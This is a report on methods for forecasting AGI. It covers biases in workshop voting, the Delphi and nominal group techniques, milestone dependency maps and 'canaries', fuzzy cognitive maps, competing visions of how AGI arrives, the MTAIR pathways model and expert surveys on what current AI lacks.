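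Jedrzejewski (2018), in *Biases in Idea Screening*, looked for this effect in two studies of open sticker voting by a class of 109 design students in 16 groups. In the first study, the students sketched ways to get children to eat vegetables, stuck the sketches on a wall and voted in silence with ten stickers each. Observers noted the first three ideas in each group to receive a sticker. Those ideas averaged 3.20 votes, compared with 1.78 for the other ideas that got any votes. Three weeks later, with new ideas and 12 stickers each, the averages were 3.61 and 1.96.

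The difference is large, but good ideas would attract both early votes and many votes even if nobody copied anyone. Jedrzejewski acknowledges that the studies cannot separate the two explanations, but randomised experiments can. Muchnik et al., in *Social Influence Bias*, manipulated ratings on a social news site. Positive manipulation made further positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final ratings by 25% on average. Negative manipulation had no comparable effect, because users tended to correct it. On this evidence, an early sticker is likely to help a weak milestone more than an early lack of stickers hurts a good one. But each participant has a limited number of stickers, so those that follow the crowd are lost to other milestones. Farjam (2021), in *The bandwagon effect in an online experiment with real political organisations*, found that showing people poll results raised votes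 for the most popular option by 7% on average, at the expense of minority and middling options.

AI agents also tend to follow earlier votes, which matters if they replace some of the panelists. In *Beyond the Strongest LLM* (2025), the answer that received the first vote won 54.1% of the time when agents could not see the running tally and 67.8% when they could.

Visible votes can also be useful. *Sequential Voting Promotes Collective Discovery in Social Recommendation Systems* (2016) reports an experiment in which people voted on explanations for online courses. Votes were more concentrated when people could see earlier ones, and the researchers suspected that this helped the group find good explanations efficiently. That is an advantage when there are too many items for anyone to read them all, but the 15 or 20 people in a workshop can usually read every note.

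Secret voting could make people more likely to favour their own ideas, since an open vote may embarrass them out of doing so. The AGI researchers at the 2009 workshop tended to favour their own designs. Jedrzejewski's students put about two of their ten stickers on their own ideas in the first study and about one of 12 in the second, close to or below an even share. But their careers did not depend on the result, and some may have wanted to look modest.

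### Private judgement with discussion

Experts can discuss a question and still vote on it in secret. Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, asked students 16 factual questions, such as what share of American deaths heart disease causes. Each student gave a private estimate. Some then discussed the question online for 90 seconds in groups of eight to ten and gave a second private estimate, while others gave a second estimate without discussion. Each condition had 92 to 96 people. Discussion made the estimates significantly more accurate on 12 of the 16 questions, while answering again without discussion improved accuracy on none.

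Gürçay and colleagues undertook the study because an earlier experiment had found no gain in accuracy when people saw only others' estimates. They suggest that people may need to hear reasons too. But they measured the errors of individuals, who can become more accurate just by moving towards the group's median, without making the median itself more accurate. In their model, someone in a group of ten who expects to do better than four of the others gives their own estimate a weight of 0.4 and the median 0.6. With a first guess of 10% and a median of 20%, they would move to 16%. An expert with an unusual view who expected to do better than few of the others would move most of the way to the median.

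In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people to find out why social influence helps some groups and harms others. It tended to help when a few wild guesses distorted the average and to harm when the first estimates were spread more evenly. This benefit probably matters less in a sticker vote, because each person's fixed allowance of stickers already prevents the equivalent of a wild guess. The researchers could also check the answers to all these tasks, whereas nobody can yet check which milestones lead to AGI.

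The nominal group technique combines private judgement with group discussion. Participants usually write ideas in silence, present them in turn, clarify them together and then vote. On the voting card in HQIP's *Nominal Group Technique* (2016), each person anonymously gives three points to a first choice, two to a second and one to a third. Because nobody can give all their points to one idea, a small group that strongly favours an idea has less influence than under cumulative voting.

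*Documentless Assessments Using Nominal Group Interviews* (2026) describes a variant for judging how well an organisation follows its own practices. Participants choose cards privately, then reveal them all at once. The person with the most unusual vote may then be asked to speak first, because a lone dissenter can lose conviction after hearing several colleagues say the opposite.

### The Delphi technique

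The Delphi technique, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, avoids the meeting. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, a moderator sends back a summary of the answers and often the reasons for them, and the experts may revise their views in further rounds. Anonymity reduces the influence of loud or eminent colleagues. Gruetzemacher says the main difficulties are finding suitable experts and keeping them through all the rounds. He also notes that much of the research on Delphi used students, and that nobody had tested how good its technology forecasts were.

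The 2020 research agenda by Gruetzemacher and colleagues is a useful example from AI, although they ranked research questions rather than milestones. They invited 32 experts, and 15 answered four open questions about what the field should study and how. Four facilitators merged repeated answers and grouped related ones. The experts could then comment anonymously on the combined list, and 12 of them rated it.

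The process avoided several problems of a sticker vote. The facilitators merged duplicates first, kept every proposed question, and collected separate ratings for importance and feasibility. They also warned readers not to treat a low score as proof that a question was unimportant.

The anonymous discussion produced only two minor comments, so experts had little chance to change each other's minds. They rated the items in a single round, so nobody revised a score after seeing the others. Experts could skip items, and each question got between 7 and 11 ratings. With nine ratings and a typical spread, an average is uncertain by about 0.3 points either way, so small differences in rank mean little. The facilitators also accidentally left one of the main questions, about the most important forecasting targets, off the rating form.

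### Changes to the workshop vote

The group could merge duplicate milestones, vote on one question at a time, and hold the first vote in secret, using phones or paper. In *Engaging members of a UK Somali community in identifying dementia research priorities*, each participant put stickers on their own set of cards instead of a shared wall. The facilitator would then show how many stickers and how many supporters each milestone had, invite supporters of the unpopular ones to explain their choices first, and hold a second secret vote.

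Simple arithmetic supports merging, but the evidence for secret voting comes from experiments in other settings, since nobody appears to have compared open and secret votes in an AGI mapping workshop. A secret vote takes a few minutes, so it doesn't need strong evidence to justify it.

The facilitator should also keep a list of every note the group removes, with its score in both votes, its supporters' reasons and its links to the rest of the map. Each entry could name a result that would justify reconsidering the note. For D, that might be a robot that cleans ten unfamiliar kitchens without help. If that happened, the group could restore the note along with its links and the reasons for it.

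## Linking milestones into chains of dependency

Voting shortens the list of milestones, but the list doesn't show what reaching one would mean for the others. If a company announced that its system keeps what it learns over months of work (milestone A in the worked example), observers would want to know whether month-long projects, robots in homes or automated research had come any closer. The arrows on a map record what the participants would expect then.

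### Building event trees and joining them

To build an event tree, participants in an AGI-SNM workshop stick a large note in the middle of a blank A3 sheet and add smaller notes for causes and outcomes, with one colour for each side. List treats both sides as hierarchies, so a cause can have its own causes further to the left. Gruetzemacher and Paradice recommend groups of three to five people for this. They use event trees for technologies and recent milestones, but the procedure suits the five future milestones in the example just as well.

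A group working on A might write three notes on the left: a cheap way to record everything the system does, a way to find the right record when it matters, and a way to adjust the system without damaging its older skills. On the right it might write B (finishes month-long projects unaided) and C (learns an unfamiliar job from a few examples). A second group, working on B, puts A on the left of its own sheet and E (runs a research programme unaided) on the right. The group with C puts A on the left and D (a robot works in unfamiliar homes) on the right. Once ribbon joins the sheets at the notes they share, the milestones form two chains with a common start:

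- A → B → E
- A → C → D

Each link needs a reason. Lessons from the first week of a month-long project should shape the work in the fourth week (A to B), and people with long experience learn a new job faster because parts of it resemble what they have done before (A to C). A research programme consists largely of projects that last a month or more (B to E). Working in a new home is in effect an unfamiliar job, because each household has its own habits and keeps things in different places (C to D).

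Once the trees are joined and a vote has condensed the map, participants look for gaps. The gap between C and D is obvious, since learning from a few examples doesn't give a robot hands that can hold a wet glass. A small group works on this gap separately, builds a tree for better robot hands, and pastes it next to D. Gruetzemacher and Paradice consider the new connections self-evident, so the facilitator adds them without the group's input. This saves time, but people are least likely to check a link that looks obvious. In List's original method, participants ask of each link, "How exactly would event A lead to event B?" In AGI-SNM, participants settle the final links by voting on whole event trees, so they may never ask that question about an individual link.

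When a note is too vague to link, the group can apply the holonic principle and link its parts instead. Milestone A could become three notes: storing what happened, retrieving it when relevant, and changing how the system works because of it. Month-long projects probably depend mostly on the first two, while learning a new job depends more on the third. An observer who read about a breakthrough in retrieval would then expect progress on B but not necessarily on C. The three parts still make up A, so a reader who wants less detail can use the larger item. The group can stop splitting when its members can say something definite about each link.

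### What an arrow can mean

Two people can draw the same arrow from X to Y and disagree about what it says.

| Meaning of X → Y | Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| X helps Y | Progress on X makes Y more likely or quicker to reach | Y comes no sooner with X than without it |
| X is necessary for Y | Y cannot happen without X | A system reaches Y without X |
| X is sufficient for Y | Once X happens, Y will follow | X happens and Y does not follow |

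*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021), which proposes a way to find early warning signs of major advances in AI, gives the arrows in its graphs the weakest meaning by default. An arrow indicates at minimum that progress on the first milestone allows further progress on the second. A group can choose a stricter meaning, for instance that the first milestone is necessary for the second.

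In the worked example, A helps B but is not necessary for it, because careful note-taking could replace it. B is not strictly necessary for E either, although it seems closer to being so, because any research programme contains long projects. The checkable wording of B draws its projects from at least five occupations, so a system that was good only at research could run a research programme and still fail B. None of the four arrows means that reaching one milestone is enough to reach the next.

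When several arrows meet at one milestone, the map should also show whether all the prerequisites are needed or any one is enough. List notes that an event often needs a set of conditions, and compares this to the military idea that a successful attack requires opportunity, capability and intention. D needs both quick learning and good hands, while B might need either lasting memory or very good note-taking.

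Whether a milestone needs all of its prerequisites or just one can make a large difference to a forecast. Suppose that each of two prerequisites has a 50% chance of arriving by a certain year, independently of the other. If the milestone needs both, the chance that they will be in place by then is 25%. If either is enough, the chance is 75%. On the wall, both cases appear as two ribbons running into one note, so the group has to write "all" or "any" beside them.

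### Cremer's interviews about the limits of deep learning

In Cremer and Whittlestone's method, experts identify milestones on the way to some event, work out how the milestones depend on one another, and then pick out those that many others depend on.

For the first step they advise against asking machine learning researchers to name milestones on the way to human-level AI, because nobody is trained to answer that. Researchers know the limits of the methods they use every day, and psychologists know which human abilities they find lacking in machines. Cremer therefore interviewed 25 experts in 2019 and early 2020 about the limits of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. *Canaries in Technology Mines*, Cremer and Whittlestone's 2020 version of the same study, lists nine specialists in machine learning, five computer scientists who work on AI, three philosophers,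 two mathematicians, two cognitive psychologists, and one expert each in animal cognition, neuroscience, neuro-informatics and engineering.

The experts answered open-ended questions, including what they believed deep learning would never be able to do and whether they saw limits that others seemed not to notice. They then named the biggest obstacles to HLMI. The study defines HLMI as AI that matches an average adult on the mental abilities needed for economically relevant tasks, which is a less strict definition than the surveys use.

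Cremer and Whittlestone turned each limit into a milestone by stating the missing ability. If an expert thought that deep learning could not handle grammar, the milestone became the ability to build and break down sentences using correct grammatical rules. The final list has 34 entries, including recognising that an object still exists when out of sight, proposing theories, and experiencing the world from a first-person perspective. They kept each expert's own terms and point out that some entries may be the same problem under two names.

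In the second step, experts should learn the basics of causal graphs, split into groups with mixed expertise and draw the dependencies. The organisers would combine the graphs, starting with the arrows the groups share, and settle the remaining disputes through discussion and a vote. Cremer and Whittlestone instead drew their graph alone, and call it "far from definitive". One of its chains runs from forming abstract concepts, to accounting for things that nobody can observe directly, to reasoning about causes.

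The third step looks for canaries, named after the birds that miners took underground to warn them of bad air. A milestone can qualify because many arrows lead out of it, so that reaching it unlocks many others. It can also qualify as a bottleneck, the only way through to some very significant milestone. Cremer and Whittlestone found three candidates:

- Representations that allow variable binding. Variable binding means attaching a symbol to a piece of information, as when a reader keeps track of who "she" is in a story. The system also has to separate an observation into its components. Cremer and Whittlestone thought that this underpins grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory.
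- Flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge and then recognise and reuse it. They expected it to unlock learning from changing data, learning continuously, and revising old interpretations in light of new information.
- Positing unobservables, the ability to use concepts that are not visible in a scene, such as the number of objects or a person's intentions.

They explain the arrows around flexible memory in most detail. One arrow leads into it, because a system cannot store raw sights and sounds efficiently without first compressing them into abstract representations. Five arrows lead from it to abilities that depend on it. Reinterpreting data requires the system to retrieve and alter what it stored. Learning from changing data and learning continuously both require it to modify old records as new ones arrive. When rewards come long after actions, the system has to remember what it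 did. Drawing an analogy requires it to compare something new with a stored representation of something earlier.

These reasons are plausible, but two people's reasoning is weak support for a map of the field. Cremer and Whittlestone used the same interviews for the 2020 version but named only the first two canaries, so the third came from their own later analysis, not from new expert evidence. They present all three as hypotheses for a wider group to check. They also argue for a low threshold, since watching a false canary does less harm than missing a real one, although they worry that a good map could speed up the research it tracks.

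### Counting arrows in the five-milestone example

A reader can find the canary in the worked example by counting, for each milestone, the arrows that lead directly out of it and the other milestones they can reach by following arrows from it. The right half of the table shows the result of reversing one arrow so that C leads to A.

| Milestone | Outgoing arrows | Reachable milestones | Outgoing arrows, C → A | Reachable milestones, C → A |
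|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: keeps what it learns | 2 | 4 (B, C, D, E) | 1 | 2 (B, E) |
| B: month-long projects | 1 | 1 (E) | 1 | 1 (E) |
| C: learns a job from a few examples | 1 | 1 (D) | 2 | 4 (A, B, D, E) |
| D: robot in unfamiliar homes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E: research programme | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the original map, A is the canary by both counts. Reversing one of the four arrows makes C the canary instead. The reversal is reasonable because months of work may contain only a few examples of any one kind of problem, so a system that needs thousands of examples would gain little from remembering that work. An organisation with money to track only one milestone would therefore choose A or C depending on which way the participants had drawn that arrow.

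The number of outgoing arrows also depends on how finely the group divides its notes. If the robotics experts split D on the original map into cooking, laundry and cleaning, C has three outgoing arrows and overtakes A, even though the experts have no new information about AI. The count of reachable milestones is more reliable here, since A would still lead to six and C to only three. Cremer and Whittlestone looked for the most outgoing arrows on a graph whose entries may overlap, so their method probably favoured abilities that the experts had described in several ways.

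Reachability also has a weakness, because help does not always carry along a chain as necessity does. If A is necessary for B, and B for E, then A is necessary for E. But lasting memory might help with long projects mainly in office work, while only skill at long laboratory projects helps with research. Memory may then help little with research, even though a chain links the two.

Someone who cares mainly about automated research might also watch B, the only milestone that leads directly to E. B would give a later warning than A but probably a more reliable one. However, if there are other ways to reach E, watching B could give no warning.

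### What language models have done since

Cremer's interviews took place before large language models became widely used, so readers can compare the graph with later events. The definition of HLMI uses the average adult as its benchmark. The mathematical results of 2026 put AI systems far beyond that level, so mathematical reasoning counts as a milestone reached.

The graph has an arrow from variable binding to mathematical reasoning, and researchers have found something like variable binding inside language models. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) examines how the model Llama3-70B works out abstract rules, such as the one that completes "lamp, road" with "lamp" after the example "cup, tree, cup". Early layers convert the words into abstract variables according to how they relate to one another, middle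 layers continue the pattern among the variables, and late layers turn the predicted variable back into a word. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a simpler kind of binding that several studies have found. For example, a language model that has been told what is in boxes A, B and C recalls what is in box B by using the box's position as second in the list.

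Language models now have both binding and mathematical ability, as one would expect from the graph. This doesn't show that binding was necessary for the mathematics, since the same increase in training could have produced both. To test that, researchers would have to disable the binding mechanism in a capable model and see whether its mathematics failed while unrelated skills survived.

Experiments on small models suggest that "necessary" may be too strong. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports on networks trained from scratch to continue abstract sequences. Models that saw few words and few rules first solved the task with simple statistics and developed symbolic mechanisms only with further training, so they could do the task before they had the mechanisms that supposedly underpin it.

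*How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (Wu, Geiger and Millière, 2025) reports a similar shortcut. The researchers trained a small model on 17-line programs in which, for example, b = 8, q = b and z = q, and asked it for the value of z. At first it had learned only that the answer must be a number, and was right about 12% of the time. Its accuracy then jumped to 56%, mainly because it had learned to give the number from one of the first two lines, where the answer often was. It later learned to trace the assignments, which brought its accuracy above 99.9%. Someone tracking this canary by test score alone would have seen a big jump before the model could bind variables in any general way.

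The canary also gave little practical warning, because Yang and colleagues found the mechanism by examining a model that could already do the reasoning. A useful canary has to be visible early enough for people to respond before the milestones that follow it. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that people may not have enough time.

Flexible memory is harder to judge as a prerequisite. Language models still do not keep what they learn for months, yet they can work out abstract rules, which is close to what the experts called analogical reasoning. If flexible memory means keeping knowledge for months, analogical reasoning does not require it. If it includes the text that a model holds in view during one session, the dependency may still hold. The milestone's definition allows both readings, so the evidence does not settle the question. The proposed dependency of continuous learning on flexible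 memory is consistent with the evidence so far, since both still seem to be missing, but the two abilities are so similar that this is hardly a test.

The general assumption that some abilities have to come before others has better evidence. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) tracked language models' performance on a set of simple tasks during training. Skills emerged in much the same order in different models, and tasks that combine several skills came after the skills they combine. The researchers could also use the models' internal workings to predict how performance on a combined task would develop, without testing it along the way. These predictions accounted for 68 to 84% of the variation, depending on the model. A consistent order does not by itself prove dependency, because harder tasks would tend to come later anyway. The study also covered only simple skills within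 the training of one kind of model, which are very different from milestones such as running a research programme.

### Fuzzy cognitive maps

So far an arrow has been either present or absent. A fuzzy cognitive map gives each arrow a weight for its strength and each milestone a value from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully present). Gruetzemacher and Paradice describe it as a version of the cognitive map that a computer can run. The software repeatedly updates every milestone from those that point to it. In a common form, the rule for milestone j is:

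x(j, t + 1) = f( w(1, j) · x(1, t) + w(2, j) · x(2, t) + … + w(n, j) · x(n, t) )

Here x(i, t) is the value of milestone i in round t, w(i, j) is the weight of the arrow from i to j (zero if there is none), and f is a function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. Some versions also add the milestone's own previous value to the sum.

Suppose the workshop gives the arrow from A to B a weight of 0.6, the arrow from A to C 0.4, and the other two arrows 0.5 each. It then holds A at 0.8 to represent a system with good but imperfect memory. B becomes 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and in the next round E becomes 0.5 × 0.48 = 0.24. These results assume that f leaves values between 0 and 1 unchanged, raises negative values to 0, and lowers values above 1 to 1. Many modellers prefer an S-shaped curve, 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s is the sum.

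| Milestone | Value with the simple cut-off | Value with the S-shaped curve |
|---|---|---|
| B | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| C | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| E | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| D | 0.16 | 0.57 |

The arrows and weights are identical in both columns. The S-shaped curve turns a sum of zero into 0.5, so B would be "half present" even if A did not exist. A value of 0.58 for E therefore doesn't mean that automated research has a 58% chance of happening or is 58% complete. Rounds don't correspond to years, and turning links into dates takes a different kind of calculation. A group can use the numbers to compare scenarios on one map, for instance to see whether progress on A or on C would raise the other milestones more.

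Adding up the inputs also works better when any one of them is enough than when all are required. If D needs both quick learning and good hands, a sum lets excellent learning make up for having no hands. A modeller could use the smallest input instead.

In the 2020 version of their study, Cremer and Whittlestone drew their graph as a fuzzy cognitive map but left the weights unspecified. They later warned that numbers can give a false sense of certainty on such broad questions. The warning seems right for this map, because even its arrows are disputed.

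### Experts who disagree about the order

Experts in the AGI-09 survey by Baum and colleagues disagreed deeply about the order of milestones. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports some of their reasons.

AI may not reach milestones in the order a person would, first passing the third grade, then holding an adult conversation, then perhaps doing Nobel-quality science. One expert thought Nobel-quality science would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine that could do such science would still have to hide its superior abilities to pass as human. Another thought the two need the same kinds of intelligence, but that the Turing test also requires a machine to fake human irrationality and emotion. A third suggested that a program might pass a third-grade exam through advances in language processing, without being as intelligent as a third-grader.

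Goertzel and colleagues were somewhat surprised by these answers and suggested that several orders might be possible, depending on how AI develops. If so, none of these three milestones is necessary for another, though progress on one might still help the rest. Experts who agree about dependencies can also disagree about order. For example, two people might both think that home robots and automated research are unrelated, but disagree about which will come first. Asking experts for an order therefore doesn't replace asking them which milestones depend on others.

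Five milestones allow 20 dependency arrows between them, counting each direction separately, and the 34 on Cremer and Whittlestone's list allow 1,122. No workshop could discuss them all, so most of the arrows missing from a map are missing because nobody thought of them.

AI could take over some of this work. In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, Ross and Ross (2026) had one language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, play five experts who judged how factors in Germany's energy transition affect one another. The simulated panel chose 15 factors and gave each three possible states, such as low, medium and high. It then scored how far each state of one factor would help or hinder each state of every other factor, from −3 to +3, and recorded its confidence. This took 1,890 scores, far more than most human panels would have the patience for. Ross and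 Ross told the simulated experts to argue and not to agree too quickly, and kept transcripts of more than 250,000 words so that readers can look up the reasoning behind a score.

However, one model playing five roles does not provide five independent opinions. Ross and Ross mention that different models could play the different roles, but models trained on much the same text would still share many errors. In an AGI workshop, a simulated panel might be most useful for proposing arrows that the human participants had overlooked, with reasons for each. The participants would then decide which to keep.

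## Separating different visions of how AGI arrives

In the worked example, one chain ends at automated research (E) and the other at a robot that works in unfamiliar homes (D). Neither ends at AGI, so to extend them, a forecaster has to decide what else AGI requires. The answer depends on the forecaster's vision, meaning their account of what kind of system AGI will be and which research will produce it.

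Small groups in an AGI-SNM workshop propose visions at the start of the second session, then explore a few of them in more depth. In List's original method, this step came in the final session. Gruetzemacher and Paradice moved it earlier, which gives some participants an endpoint to work back from.

### Working forward and backward

In the second session, the participants split into two large groups, so Gruetzemacher and Paradice strongly recommend a second facilitator. The forward group starts from the event trees of the first session and lists technologies that will probably be part of AGI's development. The backward group starts from each vision and lists technologies that would lead to it. Everyone pastes their notes to the wall and merges the overlaps, and the facilitator gives each remaining technology to a few people who build its event tree. Both groups reassess their work in the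 third session, before the facilitator joins the trees together.

If the forward group starts from today's AI agents, it might list larger training runs, longer inputs, better note-taking software and more practice in simulated offices. The backward group, starting from a machine that learns as people do, might list ways to learn from experience without losing old skills, to predict the physical results of an action, and to decide what is worth remembering.

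People who work forward build on methods that already succeed, so they tend to miss approaches that have no impressive results yet. They can also predict a long series of plausible improvements that leads to better products but not to AGI. People who work backward from a vision of AGI take that vision for granted and tend to miss whatever lies outside it. They may also skip dull but necessary steps, such as collecting the data or making the system affordable, and list requirements like "common sense" that nobody knows how to start on.

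A technology on both lists connects today's research to that vision. One that only the backward group listed may be a neglected area of research, or a sign that nobody knows how to get from today's research to that vision. One that only the forward group listed may not lead to AGI, or it may belong to a vision that no participant proposed, so the participants should ask what kind of AGI it could lead to before they remove it.

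### Six visions of AGI

Some researchers expect present architectures to reach AGI with more computing power, data and reinforcement learning. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) names Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a leading example. (Language models drafted most of this RAND report, and human researchers directed, checked and revised it.) In January 2026, Amodei predicted AI at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years. The main evidence for this vision is that performance has improved predictably with scale over several orders of magnitude. Effective computing power is also growing quickly, by about 10 times a year according to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026). That estimate multiplies yearly gains of 1.5 times from better hardware, 2.5 times from spending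 and 3 times from better algorithms, then rounds down from about 11. Sceptics doubt that the resulting performance gains will carry over to unfamiliar work.

Others think AGI needs a new way of learning. Turing Award winner Yann LeCun argues that models trained to predict the next piece of text cannot reach human-level intelligence because they lack a model of the world, sensory experience and the capacity to plan. He proposes systems that learn abstract representations by observing the world. In 2024, he expected human-level AI to take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer. Another candidate is continual learning, in which a system keeps learning after its release. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a forum post, pairs this with hierarchical planning, the ability to handle tasks nested inside other tasks. For example, making a sandwich includes getting bread,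 which includes walking to the kitchen. If AGI depends on solving such problems, forecasting its date requires predicting progress in basic science, which is hard.

The boundary between these two visions is unclear, so two people who expect the same invention might put themselves in different camps. Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, describe a relatively broad consensus that today's approach, which produces models with fixed parameters, is insufficient for AGI. But they regard continual learning as an evolution of that approach and use "paradigm shift" only for bigger changes, such as completely new architectures.

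A third group favours hybrid systems, which combine neural networks with software that applies stated rules to stated facts. Francesca Rossi of IBM argues in *Beyond big models* for "integrating different approaches, not just making models bigger". Many researchers agree. In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), 61.8% of those who answered the questions on reasoning thought that symbolic techniques, which use explicit rules, would have to make up at least half of the methods needed for human-level reasoning, though it is unclear how to measure that share. The mathematical results of 2026 support both sides to some extent, since language models found the proofs, but many were in a form that Lean, a symbolic program, can check.

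Brain emulation would copy an existing general intelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has long included it among the possible paths to AGI. Daniel Eth (2021), in *Paths To High-Level Machine Intelligence*, breaks the task into parts. Researchers would have to scan a brain in enough detail, learn how its components process information, turn the scan into a working model, and connect the model to a real or virtual body. The copy would have to behave like a person, but it wouldn't need to match the exact behavior of the person whose brain was scanned, just as a simulation can produce realistic weather without forecasting tomorrow's. Many people find the idea disturbing, so legal and social barriers could delay it even if the technology were ready.

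AI might also cover most work through many specialised services. Eric Drexler described this vision, comprehensive AI services, in a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler treats agents as one kind of product that such services can provide, and does not think progress depends on them. The world could then have very high capabilities in every field before anyone built a single agent that combined them. *Position: Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI* (2026) argues that the gains from scaling one model are shrinking and that systems of agents offer a way past this limit. Forecasters have sometimes treated services as a separate target. In their 2018 poll, Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked about five scenarios, some close to Drexler's vision and others closer to AGI. The narrower scenarios had the earliest and least uncertain forecasts.

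Finally, AI might automate AI research and find the remaining steps itself. Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues built their scenario *AI 2027* around this idea, and Amodei also expects AI that is good at coding and research to produce the next generation of models. Sarma and colleagues describe the objection that present systems may be unable to invent the architectures AGI needs, in which case people would have to make the breakthrough first. AI's mathematical discoveries in 2026 weaken this objection but don't remove it, because a computer can check a proof quickly, whereas testing an idea about AI may require a large and expensive training run.

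The table applies the milestones from the worked example to each vision: keeping what it learns over months (A), finishing month-long projects (B), learning an unfamiliar job from a few examples (C), working in unfamiliar homes (D) and running a research programme (E). The entries are judgements, and supporters of a vision might change some of them.

| Vision | Milestones it needs | Milestones it can skip | What would count against it |
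|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling and reinforcement learning | B, C | A, if long inputs and notes are enough; D | A training run costing over $10 billion raises test scores, but the model still fails at unfamiliar tasks with many steps |
| New learning method | A, C, and a method that makes them possible | E | Models with fixed parameters learn unfamiliar jobs well, using only notes as memory |
| Hybrid systems | C, and reasoning that the system can check against explicit rules | D, E | Neural networks reason reliably about unfamiliar subjects without explicit rules |
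| Brain emulation | A detailed scan, the relevant neuroscience and a body | A to E | Researchers simulate a small animal's fully scanned nervous system, and it does not behave like the animal |
| Specialised services | B, with several systems working together | A and C, if developers can build or update a service for each job | General models keep beating specialised systems at the specialists' own jobs |
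| Automated AI research | E | A to D, except where E depends on them | AI does most AI research for years without finding what is missing |

Milestone A was the canary on the example map, but only one of the six visions strictly requires it, while three require C. An organisation that is unsure which vision is right might therefore prefer to watch C. Brain emulation requires none of the five milestones, so progress towards it would not show on this map. An emulation that behaved like a person would presumably acquire A, B and C at once.

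### The "Paths to High-Level Machine Intelligence" model

The *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* project, whose collaborators included Gruetzemacher, maps the hypotheses behind debates about catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and aims to turn the map into software that accepts probabilities. Eth's post covers the part about routes to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). HLMI here means machines that can, individually or collectively, do almost all the economically relevant information processing that people do, or quickly learn to do it, and the definition excludes physical work.

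One module estimates how much computing power a project could buy in each year, by dividing its budget by the price of computing. Another estimates what HLMI requires, using seven pathways:

- evolutionary algorithms, including simulated evolution;
- present deep learning with ordinary improvements;
- hybrids of statistical and symbolic AI;
- designs based on cognitive science;
- brain emulation;
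- neuromorphic AI, which borrows the brain's low-level workings without copying a whole brain;
- other methods, including ones that nobody has proposed yet.

A pathway generally succeeds once its hardware and software are both ready, and HLMI arrives when the first pathway succeeds. If H(i) and S(i) are the dates when hardware and software are ready for pathway i, the date of HLMI is:

T = the earliest, over all pathways i, of the later of H(i) and S(i)

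Suppose that deep learning has the hardware in 2030 and the software in 2036, while brain emulation has the hardware in 2034 and the software in 2060. Deep learning succeeds in 2036 and emulation in 2060, so HLMI arrives in 2036. Faster chips would not change this date, but better deep learning software would.

The formula can turn errors in the inputs into bias. Taking the earliest pathway favours pathways whose estimated dates are too early, while waiting for the last requirement favours requirements whose estimated dates are too late. Eth and the other modellers note both biases but do not know which is larger.

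Pathways can also share assumptions. One is the "hard paths hypothesis", that few environments push a learner towards general intelligence. If it is true, both simulated evolution and deep learning are harder, because both need a suitable environment or dataset. Another is the "bitter lesson", that methods which exploit more computing power have tended to beat handcrafted ones. The more someone believes it, the less they should expect from hybrids. New evidence can therefore change the odds of several pathways at once, and a forecaster who treats them as independent will probably be overconfident that at least one will succeed soon.

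The modellers estimate the chance of an unknown method emerging from how often new methods have appeared in the past. Researchers had proposed about six methods in the 65 years since 1956, so the modellers put the chance of a new one in any year at about 6/65, or 9%. They acknowledge that this estimate is naive.

The model also estimates a date in two ways that don't require choosing a pathway. One extrapolates the rate of automation and progress in AI's subfields. The other compares HLMI with earlier developments and gives the chance of success in a given year as 1/(Y + m), where Y is the number of years people have already tried and m depends on how quickly similar projects succeeded. An illustration that the modellers call dubious counts years from 1956 and sets m to 44, a value based on nuclear energy, the internet and a cure for cancer. The chance of HLMI in 2022 is then 1/(66 + 44),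 or 0.9%. The model combines these two estimates with the pathway-based one in a weighted average.

Two of the six visions, specialised services and automated AI research, have no pathway of their own. Specialised services fit the word "collectively" in the definition, and extrapolating automation suits them well. Automated AI research appears only as a factor that speeds up improvements in algorithms. The model contains no loops, so it cannot represent a repeating cycle in which better AI produces better research, which produces still better AI. A forecaster who expects E to supply all the missing steps cannot easily express that view in the model.

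### Surveys and interviews about what is missing

AAAI's 2025 survey is the most cited evidence on how researchers divide between these visions. Of the respondents, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The survey supported a report that 24 experienced researchers worked on from summer 2024 to spring 2025.

The survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% a corporate research environment. About a fifth were students, and just over half came from North America. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered those on reasoning and 31% those on robots and other embodied AI, so the 76% may describe fewer than 475 people. People at the companies that train the largest models might have answered differently, though they have a commercial interest in scaling.

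Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported the question as one about large language models. The original wording covers every current approach, which makes the result more pessimistic in one respect. But it covers only "scaling up" those approaches, so someone who thinks AGI needs just one modest addition, such as better memory, could answer "unlikely", as could someone who thinks the field must start again. The 76% therefore shows that most respondents thought something was missing, but not how much. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the panel's list of gaps includes long-term planning, continual learning, a structured memory of past events, and causal reasoning.

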